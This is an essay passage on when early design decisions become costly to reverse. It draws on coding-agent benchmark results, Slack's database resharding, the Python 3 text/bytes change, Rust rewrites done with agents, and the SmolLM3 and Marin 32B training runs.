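How much an early decision can matter depends on how much later stages use its results. The six FeatureLoop researchers also built FeatureArc, and they first tried to do so by splitting single feature requests into stages. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that these stages turned out to be largely independent tasks. Splitting a task makes it longer, but doesn't necessarily make the later stages depend on the earlier ones.

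FeatureLoop has 73 tasks, each with 2 to 10 stages. They come from the histories of real projects, where developers had extended the same feature several times. On average, an earlier stage has already changed 54.3% of the files that a later stage changes. Agents receive one specification at a time and never learn whether their code passed.

The ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed the whole feature only 28.5% of the time. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. The drop shows that later stages depend on earlier work, but most of it seems to come from ordinary bugs. Agents got the new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage and 22.6% after failing it. The gap was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. Agents also failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the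 stages that followed a failure.

If design problems emerged late, the pass rate should instead fall among runs that had passed every stage so far. In those runs, the pass rate at later stages stayed between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. This is fairly good evidence against large hidden design problems, but the runs that survive to later stages come disproportionately from strong agents and easy tasks, which could hide a decline.

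By a rough calculation, ordinary failures alone could explain the completion rate for two-stage features. If an agent passes the first stage 62.7% of the time and each later stage 70.1% of the time, it should complete a two-stage feature in 44% of runs, and the actual rate was 44.4%. For five stages the same calculation gives 15%, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more. Some of those features have more than five stages, and long ones may be harder at every stage. Early choices that are hard to undo could also explain part of the gap, and the published results don't rule this out.

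Each FeatureArc specification also settles some early decisions for the agent by listing the function names, parameters and error messages that other code will rely on. An agent can still organise its code badly, but it has less freedom to choose a public interface that causes trouble later.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger fall. Its benchmark, originally called *EvoClaw*, contains 98 milestones, with 109 dependencies between them, from the histories of seven projects. Agents scored over 80% when they started each milestone from the project's correct code, but when they had to build on their own earlier work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The models tested date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

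The score combines recall, the share of required new tests that the agent makes pass, with precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass, so it is not a pass rate. A milestone has about 17 new tests on average and more than 6,000 old ones. Suppose an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 100 old ones, less than 2% of the total. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is about 15% and its score about 26%. A single bug in widely used code can therefore greatly reduce a milestone's score, and can keep lowering the score until someone fixes it.

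This appears to be much of what happened. Recall kept rising steadily as the projects went on, so agents could still add features to their own code. Precision levelled off because they kept breaking old behaviour. Of the failures they traced, Deng and colleagues attribute about 57% to logic errors, where the agent worked on the right thing but got it wrong. Their other categories are missing pieces and unnecessary changes. None of these covers a poor design that passed its tests, so their analysis couldn't have shown how often such a design was to blame.

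Replacing an agent's code with the project's own code removes both the agent's bugs and its design choices. A more informative experiment would fix only the bugs, then let the agent continue with its own design. If the score recovered to about 80%, design would hardly matter on this benchmark. The closest available evidence is FeatureArc's results after stages the agent passed, which suggest that fixing the bugs would recover most of the loss.

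The clearest sign of structural problems comes from the nine FeatureLoop tasks that no model completed, even with corrections. Feng and colleagues traced 32.4% of the failures on these tasks to different parts of a program keeping inconsistent versions of the same information, such as a list of components that the drawing code doesn't share. On tasks that some models completed, the figure was 2.6%. Fixing one part doesn't remove the inconsistency, so an early decision about where to keep the information could matter a great deal. But there are no successful runs on these tasks to compare with, and an agent could also introduce the inconsistency in its last change.

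## Stored data and public interfaces: Slack's sharding and Python 3

During a benchmark run, nobody saves data in the agent's program or writes other software that calls it, so the agent can undo almost any decision by editing its own code. Software already in use is harder to change, because customers need their data kept safe and other programmers rely on the old behaviour. For these reasons, the developers of the chat service Slack and the programming language Python each spent years reversing an early decision.

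### How Slack split its database

Slack's customers work in *workspaces*, each with its own channels and messages. One database machine can't serve them all, so Slack used *sharding*, which means splitting a database into parts, called *shards*, across many machines. According to *Scaling Datastores at Slack with Vitess*, a post from late 2020, Slack kept all of a workspace's data on one shard, alongside the data of thousands of other workspaces. A small separate database listed the shard for each workspace so that the application could find the data.

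This design had advantages for a young company. Engineers could add a feature easily because everything it needed was in one place, and they could trace a customer's complaint to the right database within minutes. When more customers signed up, Slack just added shards.

The weakness was that a workspace could use only one shard's capacity. Suppose each shard can handle 100 queries a second, where a query is a request to read or change data. One large workspace needs 150 queries a second and fifty small ones need 1 each, for a total of 200. Three shards have enough capacity for that total, but the large workspace has to fit on one shard, which would be overloaded no matter how many others Slack added. If Slack assigned each channel to a shard instead, it could spread the large workspace's channels across all three shards, and each would handle about 67 queries a second.

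Slack did run into this problem. Its biggest customers filled the largest machines available, while most of the other machines were lightly used. Engineers couldn't easily predict which customers would grow, and couldn't easily move them when they did, so they left a lot of spare capacity on almost every machine. When a shard failed, every customer on it lost all access to Slack.

New products made things worse because they conflicted with the assumption that all of a team's data is on one shard. Enterprise Grid, launched in 2017, lets a large company link several workspaces, and Slack Connect lets separate companies share channels. For Enterprise Grid, Slack gave each company its own shard for shared data. The servers then had to check the workspace's shard, try the company's shard if the data wasn't there, and check permissions at both levels.

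### Three years of moving data

By autumn 2016, Slack had thousands of database machines, and its engineers were regularly working around the limits of the design. They first considered changing the sharding rule inside their own application. Prototypes showed that this change would be slow to make, because code in many places depended on the old layout. Even counting the messages in a channel required knowing which team the channel belonged to.

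The engineers chose Vitess instead, an open-source system that spreads a MySQL database (the kind Slack already used) across machines. Vitess can split different data by different rules, so Slack could split messages by channel. The engineers began with one minor feature, which posts news feeds into a channel. To move its data safely, they had the application write every change to both the old database and the new one, copied the existing records across, and compared query results from the two.

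The migration began in 2017. Three years later, Vitess handled 99% of Slack's queries, which peaked at 2.3 million a second, and the engineers expected to move the last 1% within two months. Queries had risen by 50% in a single week in March 2020, when the pandemic sent people home to work, and Slack reports that it couldn't have kept up with the increase for its largest customers on the old layout.

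Because its design was flexible, Vitess also helped with projects that nobody had in mind when Slack chose it, such as storing customers' data in particular regions of the world.

After the data had moved, Slack's software still assumed that each request came from one workspace. Slack's *Unified Grid* describes a second project to deal with this. Slack's apps had always identified themselves with a token containing a user and a workspace, and the servers used the workspace to find data and check permissions. But many people in large companies now belonged to several workspaces and missed messages while switching between them. Showing everything in a single view meant updating thousands of database queries, permission checks and APIs (the calls Slack's apps make to its servers).

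This took scores of engineers almost two years, and they finished releasing the result to customers in March 2024. Some of the calls needed little work because of the earlier migration. For example, Slack now split messages by channel, so the servers could find them without knowing the workspace. For other calls, the engineers made the app ask the user to pick a workspace, or made the server search up to 50 of the user's workspaces, one at a time.

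### Should Slack have chosen differently?

Slack probably should not have built a more elaborate design at the start. The problems appeared late and the decision was hard to reverse, but it only partly passes the test of foreseeability. Anyone could have worked out in 2013 that a customer might outgrow a machine, but it was much less clear whether Slack would ever have such a customer. A more elaborate design would also have slowed down a product that might have failed anyway. In the earlier calculation with two designs, *s* was very large, but *p* was small and the extra building time would have come at the worst moment.

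The decision about Enterprise Grid is a better candidate. According to Slack's *Maximum Warp*, the company knew when it started building the product in 2015 that it would need an entirely new data model and would still have to support its existing teams. Slack added a layer for companies above the workspaces and left each user working in one workspace at a time. Because the product was meant to link workspaces, a designer might have asked what would happen once employees belonged to several of them.

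Slack notes that engineers usually advise building new behaviour on top of the existing architecture, to save time and reduce risk. Slack followed that advice and had problems later as a result, but the advice may still have been right in 2015. Most Enterprise Grid users were in only one workspace at first, so a bigger redesign would have delayed the launch to solve a problem that few people had yet.

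Keeping everything that depended on the layout in one part of the program would have taken less work as a precaution. Judging by the prototypes, it could have saved a lot of the later work. But this is textbook advice, like keeping language-specific details in one place in SlopCodeBench's `code_search`, so it doesn't require much lookahead.

### Text and bytes in Python 2

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and an *encoding* is a rule for turning characters into bytes. Most common encodings use the same bytes for unaccented English letters, so "abcd" becomes 97, 98, 99, 100 in nearly all of them, but they differ on most other characters. In UTF-8, now the most widely used encoding, "José" has four characters but takes five bytes.

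In Python 2, the usual type for text was `str`, a sequence of bytes that could hold encoded text or part of a photograph. *Why Python 3 exists*, a post on snarky.ca by one of Python's core developers, gives this ambiguity as the main reason for the break with Python 2. Python 2 also had a `unicode` type that could hold only text, but using it was optional, and programmers often didn't.

When a program joined a `str` to a `unicode`, Python 2 automatically converted the bytes to text, normally treating them as plain English characters. A program that joined a `unicode` greeting to a customer's name stored as a `str` would therefore work for "Jose" and crash for "José". A programmer who tested it only with English names would miss the problem.

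Coghlan (2012) explains in *Python 3 Q & A* that the error message for such a crash almost never pointed to the code at fault, because the bytes had usually entered the program somewhere else. Sometimes the program didn't crash. If it joined two `str` values in different encodings, it produced garbled text and passed it on to other programs.

It's hard to blame the original design, because Python predates Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. Guido van Rossum started writing Python in December 1989 and released it in February 1991, eight months before the first volume of the Unicode standard came out.

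The developers had more information in 2000, when they added the `unicode` type. They left `str` unchanged and made Python convert between the two types automatically, which was convenient and kept old programs working. They could have foreseen some of the confusion, but Coghlan writes that they and other programmers learned a lot about handling Unicode well over the next six years.

### Breaking other people's programs

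Python 3 separated the two meanings. A `str` is always text, and a new type called `bytes` is always raw data. Joining them raises an error immediately, so programmers find the mistake earlier than they did in Python 2.

The change broke many existing programs that depended on the old ambiguity between text and encoded bytes. Coghlan, in *Python 3 and ASCII Compatible Binary Protocols*, describes how developers of web frameworks, who had relied on it deliberately, could no longer easily write code that worked on both. Other programs depended on it by accident. To fix any of these programs, somebody had to work out which strings were text and which were data, and the old code often didn't make that clear.

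Python's developers faced much the same choice as Feldman did with Make's tab, and they chose the opposite. They began planning Python 3 in 2004, when the language was becoming popular. According to snarky.ca, they assumed that people would eventually write more code in Python 3 than they ever had in Python 2, and concluded that if they were going to fix their design mistakes, they should do it soon.

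A hypothetical example shows why timing mattered. Suppose 1 million programs exist, each would take 20 hours to convert, and programmers will write another 10 million. Fixing the language is worthwhile if it saves more than 2 hours on each new program. If the developers wait until 5 million programs exist, with 6 million still to come, the fix has to save almost 17 hours on each new one.

The core developers were too optimistic about the transition, though. They hoped the community would accept one last Python 2 release with new features and then move on, but many projects spent years writing code in the subset of the language that worked in both versions. Coghlan recalls that people questioned whether the core developers were looking after the language responsibly, and that this mostly stopped only after Python 3.5 came out in September 2015, eleven years after planning for Python 3 began.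 The developers have since decided never to make such a large change so abruptly again.

Coghlan accepts that developers of networking libraries, web frameworks and similar code did a lot of the work of changing to Python 3 on behalf of their users, and often gained little or nothing from it. One of these developers, Ronacher (2014), argued in *More About Unicode in Python 2 and 3* that Python 2 was the better language for handling text and bytes.

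The developers made a new mistake while fixing the old one. In Python 3, the first item of the `bytes` value for "abc" is the number 97, but the first item of the text string "abc" is the string "a". Coghlan thinks `bytes` should have worked the same way as text. The developers could easily have changed this behavior before the first release, when they were still reworking the type, but now too many Python 3 programs depend on it.

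### The change at Dropbox

Dropbox's desktop program contained more than a million lines of Python. A small team first tried to move it to Python 3 in 2015, during a week that Dropbox sets aside for experiments (Yang, 2019, *Incrementally migrating over one million lines of code*). Their version could sign in and sync some files, but many features were broken and the company later discarded much of the work. Another team made more lasting progress in 2016, partly by using Mypy, which checks a program for mismatched types without running it. Dropbox assigned staff to the project in early 2017.

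The difference between text and bytes caused the most trouble, mainly where the program converted data to save or send it. Code that turned bytes into a `str` had worked in Python 2. In Python 3 it still ran, but it added the letter b and a pair of quotation marks to the contents. The altered text could go unnoticed and end up in stored data.

*How Dropbox Migrated to Python 3* (Bélanger and DeVille, September 2018) announced that Dropbox's move to Python 3 was complete. The move had taken about three years from the first attempt and about a year and a half from when Dropbox staffed it. For roughly seven months of that time, the code was largely ready and the company was watching for crashes, first among its own employees and then among people testing early versions. Throughout the move, programmers had to write code that ran in both Python 2 and Python 3 so that Dropbox could keep releasing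 the Python 2 version.

### Basecamp runs out of numbers

Not every disruptive database failure calls for lookahead. Basecamp, a project management service, records almost everything its users do in a single database table. Each new row gets the next ID number, and the ID column used an ordinary integer type, which has a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The table reached that number on the morning of 8 November 2018. For almost five hours, customers could read their existing messages and files but couldn't add or change anything.

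The fix was to switch the column to a larger integer type, which goes up to about 9.2 quintillion. This type takes four more bytes per row, or about 8.6 gigabytes for the whole table when it filled up, which is very little storage for a company of this kind.

Basecamp (2018) called the outage avoidable in its postmortem. Ruby on Rails, the programming framework Basecamp had created, had made the larger type its default in 2017. Basecamp's engineers were working on expanding the table in the days before the outage, but they misjudged how fast the numbers were running out.

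The problem appeared late, because a table with a thousand rows works equally well with either integer type. It was foreseeable, because the limit is a fixed number. But a programmer could avoid it without working out any consequences, by following the simple rule "use the larger integer for ID numbers." By 2017 the framework applied this rule automatically to new tables.

Reversing the decision was also fairly easy. Every old ID number was still valid in a larger column, so nobody had to decide what to do with them. Slack, by contrast, had to move its data to different machines and rewrite the code that looked for it, and Python programmers had to decide whether their strings were text or bytes.

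The table applies the four tests to these decisions. As before, the verdicts are rough.

| Decision | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split data by workspace (Slack, by 2013) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Add companies on top of workspaces (Slack, 2015–2017) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, as the usual advice favoured it |
| Use one type for text and bytes (Python, by 1991) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
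| Convert between the types automatically (Python, 2000) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Use the smaller integer (Basecamp) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of the decisions clearly passes all four tests, although they led to some of the best-known and most expensive reversals of their kind. Foreseeability is usually the obstacle. The verdicts could also easily be too generous, because companies write about the layouts they had to replace and not the ones that lasted. Many small companies must have split their data by customer and never regretted it.

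### When agents make rewriting cheap

All these reversals happened before AI agents could do much of the work. For decades, programmers treated rewriting a large program from scratch as almost taboo. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) quotes Joel Spolsky, who in 2000 called this "the single worst strategic mistake" a software company can make, and then lists several companies that have recently done it.

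One early example comes from Ladybird, a new web browser written mostly in C++. Its founder, Kling, wanted to move parts of it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how he used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to translate much of the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust and took two weeks. Kling would have expected it to take several months by hand.

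Kling chose which parts to translate and guided the agents with hundreds of short prompts. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. The new version passed every test that the old one passed, more than 65,000 in total, and Kling also browsed the web with both versions running side by side to check that their output matched.

A much larger rewrite followed in May. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. Its creator began writing it in 2021 in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and credits Zig with making it possible to build the first version alone in a year. But memory leaks and crashes kept appearing as Bun grew. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) writes that choosing a language was, until very recently, "a one-way decision for a project like Bun".

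The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated it into Rust, and at least two other copies reviewed each change for mistakes. The work took 11 days and about $165,000 of computation at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, and that the team would never have done it. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the three engineers would have cost about 4.5 times as much as the agents and taken about 33 times as long.

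Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and the estimate for human engineers is a guess. The 11 days also exclude a lot of later checking. In early July, eight weeks after the team adopted the new code, Bun still offered it to the public only as a preview, although Anthropic had been using it in Claude Code since mid-June. Even if the true saving was half as large, a single engineer could now reverse in weeks a decision that had been practically irreversible.

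GitHub also moved the program behind its Copilot agent to about 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) says in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that this rewrite would not have been feasible before agents. It took about 14.5 weeks while normal releases continued, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes how Microsoft switched Copilot Cowork from Python to Rust while customers were using it. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded from Bun that programming languages increasingly no longer lock projects in.

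On the four tests, the choice of Zig had drawbacks that appeared late and were partly foreseeable, and probably no standard rule settled it. It would also have counted as hard to reverse before 2026 but arguably no longer does, so a team starting a similar project has less reason to agonise over the language.

### What a rewrite leaves in place

The Ladybird and Bun rewrites took so little work in large part because they changed the code inside a program while keeping its behaviour the same. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so the team could run all of them, with more than a million checks, on the new version without changing any. If Sumner had also changed how Bun behaved, many of those tests would have been wrong, and somebody would have had to decide what to replace them with.

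Both projects also deliberately kept the old internal design. Kling's Rust code closely follows the C++ version, and Sumner asked for code that looked like a direct translation of the Zig, to be improved later. The projects are therefore strong evidence that agents can change a program's language with little effort, but weaker evidence that agents can fix a bad architecture.

Even a million checks missed some problems, and the Bun team found and fixed 19 things that the rewrite had broken. In one case, an agent had used a temporary value for the size of a block of memory, which lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to 270,272. Bun crashed on some real projects that exceeded the new limit. The failure resembles Basecamp's outage, except that fixing it didn't require changing any stored data.

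Changes to stored data are harder to speed up. According to the timeline Basecamp published during its outage, its engineers took 31 minutes to diagnose the problem and write and test a fix. The database then took about three hours to apply the change, and the engineers spent most of the remaining time making sure that eight databases in two locations agreed. If an agent had written a perfect fix instantly, the outage would have been only about a tenth shorter.

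Agents would probably have helped Slack more with its later redesign than with its move to Vitess. They could have written the code that copied data into Vitess and compared the results, but Slack would still have needed to move its customers' live data a piece at a time and check that it was correct. The redesign mostly involved updating thousands of calls and permission checks. Slack ran its existing tests under the new assumptions and got a list of hundreds of failing test groups to fix. Agents are good at working through a list like that, and with them the two-year project might take a few months today.

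Outside users pose a different problem. If Python's developers made their change now, agents could convert most programs much faster than people did, and could often tell from the surrounding code whether a string was text or data. But Python's developers couldn't use agents to change other people's projects. Each owner would have to notice the change, agree to it, and test the result. Dropbox's seven months of watching for crashes would also be hard to shorten, because some problems appear only when enough people use a program for long enough.

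Faster coding could even make it more important to look ahead on decisions like these. In the earlier example, design A takes 2 hours to build, design B takes 5, and there is a 0.5 chance of having to switch from A to B. Suppose that switching takes 4 hours of coding and 1 hour of moving data, and that agents then make all coding ten times faster but can't speed up moving data.

| | Expected cost of A | Cost of B | Better choice |
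|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 + 0.5 × (4 + 1) = 4.5 hours | 5 hours | A |
| With coding ten times faster | 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.4 + 1) = 0.9 hours | 0.5 hours | B |

Both designs take less effort to build, but moving the data still takes an hour, which becomes large compared with the extra effort of building B. Without data to move, A would be better in both cases, since all the coding effort would fall in proportion. In practice, agents may speed up rewriting more than designing something new, because the old program and its tests specify exactly what to produce. That would favour the greedy choice for internal code, but the reasons to think ahead about stored data and public interfaces would remain.

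## Committing compute to a long training run: SmolLM3 and Marin 32B

Agents can't do much to shorten the training of a large language model, because most of that time is spent on computation. Before the run begins, the developers choose the architecture, the mix of training text and settings such as the *learning rate* (how much the model changes at each step). The run then occupies hundreds of processors for weeks, and every day of it depends on those choices.

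Two teams have published unusually frank accounts of their 2025 training runs. One, at the AI company Hugging Face, trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other, from a project that began at Stanford University, trained Marin 32B, which has 32 billion.

SmolLM3's main run used 276,480 GPU-hours to train on 11 trillion tokens. Restarting after 1 trillion tokens would waste about 25,000 GPU-hours, and restarting halfway would waste about 138,000. The choices behind a run therefore take more compute to undo each day, unless the developers can repair the model without restarting.

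### A hundred small tests

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes more than 100 small test runs that SmolLM3's developers made before and during the main run. The standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight GPUs about a day and a half. Other tests used the full 3-billion-parameter model but stopped at 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final length. The developers changed one thing at a time and kept a change only if it helped.

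Some results went against published advice. One paper recommended that code make up 25% of the training text, but SmolLM3's scores on English benchmarks fell noticeably at that level, so the developers settled on 10%.

They didn't always choose the option that scored best, though. A learning rate of 0.0003 did slightly better than 0.0002 in the short tests, but they chose 0.0002 because the higher rate made instability more likely in a long run. Traditionally, the learning rate is lowered along a curve that depends on the planned length of the run. They instead held it steady and lowered it only near the end, which gave equally good results and let them extend the run later without starting again.

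A third choice came from experience with the previous model, SmolLM2, which had been hard to adapt to long documents at the end of its training. For SmolLM3, the developers chose an architecture from the start that would make this stage easier, and it did.

### SmolLM3 starts again

Within hours of launch, training slowed sharply because the storage system couldn't keep all 24 terabytes of text ready for use. The engineers moved the data, but the slowdowns continued because the program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps in the run. In the short tests, the index had been too small to matter. The engineers replaced the program, reshuffled the data and relaunched.

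For two days, the new run's *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell as expected. But after about 1 trillion tokens of training, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same point, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on a weaker mix of data.

The cause was a bug in how the software split the model. SmolLM3 didn't fit in one GPU's memory, so each copy was spread over two. Both halves started from the same random numbers instead of different ones, so the model still learned, but less efficiently. The engineers had already tested almost everything else that was new, so they soon suspected the splitting. They confirmed it by training a smaller model with and without the split, and had a fix within a day of noticing the poor scores. They then restarted training from zero because they expected the damaged model to end up about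 as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost.

| Use of compute | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Tests for the main design and data | 69,120 | 15.8% |
| Tests for later stages of training | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | 437,760 | 100% |

The shares are based on Hugging Face's table, which lists 15 days for the first group of tests. The accompanying text gives 20 days, which would raise that group's share to 20%.

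None of those tests revealed the bug, even though the 3-billion-parameter ones also split the model. They compared one design with another, and when both have the same bug, the comparison can still show which is better but not that both are worse than they should be. A comparison with an older model that didn't have the bug exposed it.

A suitable test would have been two standard runs, one with the split and one without, which would take about 576 GPU-hours. The bug wasted 80 times as much compute, so the test was worth running if the chance of such a bug was above 1 in 80. But nobody knew in advance where to look, and 80 precautionary tests would have used as much compute as the restart. Agents that choose experiments on a fixed compute budget face the same kind of trade-off.

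### Marin 32B's missing component

Marin's developers prefer to start training early and make changes along the way. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the team was down to one full-time research engineer that summer, helped by a few PhD students.

Marin's retrospective describes a run that had many more *loss spikes*, or sudden jumps in loss, than the project's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. At first, the loss soon recovered each time. Outside experts disagreed about how serious the spikes were, and some said the run was doomed. The team tried limiting how far the model could change in one step, then skipping suspicious steps altogether, but these measures at best made the spikes milder. At around 80,000 steps, the loss jumped and didn't return to its previous level. The team tried two fixes that didn't change the architecture, but they worked only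 briefly.

The original design lacked a component called QK-Norm. A language model compares a list of numbers called a query with other lists called keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one. If these numbers grow too large, training can become unstable. QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before the model compares them.

The team took the model from step 80,000, added QK-Norm, and gradually raised the learning rate from a low level again. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

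The failed repairs had used roughly another 20 billion tokens, so making up for the missing QK-Norm took about 30 billion in total. Starting again would have thrown away 2.679 trillion, about 90 times as many and 42% of the 6.437 trillion that went into the finished model. These figures don't include the engineer's time. Nobody trained a second model with QK-Norm from the start, so adding it late may have left some small weakness that a comparison would have shown. But the finished model beat OLMo 2 32B, previously the best fully open model, on 14 of 19 benchmarks.

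The mistake that used the most compute came later, in the cooldown, the final phase of training, when developers lower the learning rate and use higher-quality text. The team discarded the first cooldown after 1.074 trillion tokens because questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, had got into the training data through an old copy of a dataset, and because the shuffling method had put similar texts close together. The team went back to the model saved before the cooldown and repeated the whole phase. Repeating it used about 36 times as many tokens as the trouble over QK-Norm, and about 14% of all the tokens processed in the project.

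### Extrapolating from small models

Researchers look ahead in a more systematic way by training models of several small sizes and fitting a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss of a larger one. The most common form is:

loss = *E* + *A*/*p*^*a* + *B*/*d*^*b*

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove. Researchers estimate *E* and the other four constants from the small runs.

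An invented example shows why this is better than picking whichever design does best in the small test. For simplicity, the loss depends only on a model's size *n*, measured in multiples of the smallest model's size.

| Size (*n*) | Design X: 2.0 + 2.0/√*n* | Design Y: 2.2 + 1.6/√*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 2.60 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 2.36 |

A team that looked only at the smallest models would choose Y. Fitting a curve to the first three sizes shows that X improves faster and should have the lower loss at size 100. But at that size, the floor makes up more than 90% of the loss. If the team overestimated X's floor by 0.2, it would predict a loss of 2.40 for X and wrongly choose Y.

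This kind of error is common. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to separate samples of runs with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because their estimates of the loss floor varied. With careful methods, the laws still predicted losses well for models up to 268 million parameters, about eight times the largest model in the fit.

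Being careful mostly meant trying many combinations of settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 at each model size, they couldn't find a usable scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs take so little compute that 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters use only as much as one run at a billion.

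Extrapolation can reach much further. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a page about one of the project's 2026 models, describes a forecast that the team registered before training a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. By then the standard recipe included QK-Norm.

Choosing training data this way is harder because the right settings depend on the data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a popular dataset with a version that had more duplicates removed. The original did better at one learning rate, and the other version did better at a slightly higher one. Researchers usually train on every dataset with the same settings to be fair, so they may pick the dataset that happens to suit those settings. Wang and colleagues found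 that using an extremely low learning rate largely solved this problem. Across 23 datasets, it raised the rank correlation between a small model's results and those of a carefully tuned larger model to above 0.95. But the larger model had only a billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for the biggest models.

### Faults that appear only at scale

A scaling law predicts the loss of a run in which nothing goes wrong. Small runs can't reveal a fault that appears only in larger ones, so a scaling law fitted to them can't predict it. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that only larger experiments can confirm that results extrapolate to larger scales.

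A test can be large in one respect, such as model size, and small in another, such as length. Marin's developers had tried models with 22 billion and 70 billion parameters without QK-Norm, and they described those trials as "buttery smooth" in a post written soon after the repair. Model size alone therefore can't explain the spikes. The trials were presumably much shorter than the real run, and other settings may have differed too.

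SmolLM3's slowdowns are a clearer case, because the engineers could reproduce them on a single machine with eight GPUs, as long as they configured the software for the full number of steps. A short test run with the real settings would have used little compute and revealed the problem before 384 GPUs were waiting for data, even if nobody had predicted it.

Forecasts can still limit the damage from faults they don't predict. If a run falls behind its expected loss or scores, the developers have a reason to investigate while restarting would still waste little compute. SmolLM3's developers used saved results from SmolLM2 for this comparison. Lourie and colleagues likewise suggest that when an expected scaling law fails to appear, there may be a problem with the settings, the model or the code.

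### How much compute goes to experiments

At AI companies, final runs account for a much smaller share of compute than they did for SmolLM3. The research group Epoch AI first estimated this share for OpenAI's spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

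| Company | Period | Spending on compute for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments that prepared for a final run, but also for generating artificial training text, basic research, and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because one model, Hailuo 02, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. The 2024 split is the latest available for OpenAI. Epoch AI was still citing it in 2026, although OpenAI had by then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year.

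SmolLM3's 63% covers a single project that reused a proven recipe and mostly existing datasets, so it isn't directly comparable to the company figures. But those figures suggest that a failed run matters less to a large developer. If OpenAI had lost a tenth of the compute for all its final runs in 2024, it would have lost about 1% of its research and development compute.

Denain and Wu also ask whether companies behind the leaders can spend less on experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Marin's experience shows how copying could help, since other teams had already reported that QK-Norm prevents spikes.

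### Design choices and plain bugs

The table applies the four tests to the main decisions and bugs in the two projects. The verdicts are again rough.

| Decision or bug | Type | Late cost? | Costly to reverse? | Foreseeable? | No standard rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out QK-Norm (Marin) | Design | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Use a cheap shuffling method (Marin) | Design | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
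| Choose between two learning rates (SmolLM3) | Design | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Prepare early for long documents (SmolLM3) | Design | Yes | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Start both halves from the same random numbers (SmolLM3) | Bug | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Train on benchmark questions (Marin) | Bug | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Leaving out QK-Norm gets a "no" for reversal cost only because adding it later worked. The team couldn't have known that it would when they left it out, and even when they added it, they thought they might have to throw the result away. A careful planner would have allowed for some chance of losing trillions of tokens of training.

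The problem was also only partly foreseeable. The Marin team admits they knew QK-Norm was a good idea but thought they could do without it. They had some reason to think so, because their own trials had gone well and Meta had trained much larger Llama 3 models without it. But they had copied their model's dimensions from OLMo 2 32B, whose developers were among those who had recommended QK-Norm, and they could have followed that advice without foreseeing the problem.

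Preparing for long documents comes closest to passing all four tests. Any problem with them would have appeared only at the end of training, when changing the architecture might have meant repeating most of the run. But the developers had already had this problem with SmolLM2, so they could rely on their memory of it. Marin's repair also suggests that some architecture changes are possible late in a run.

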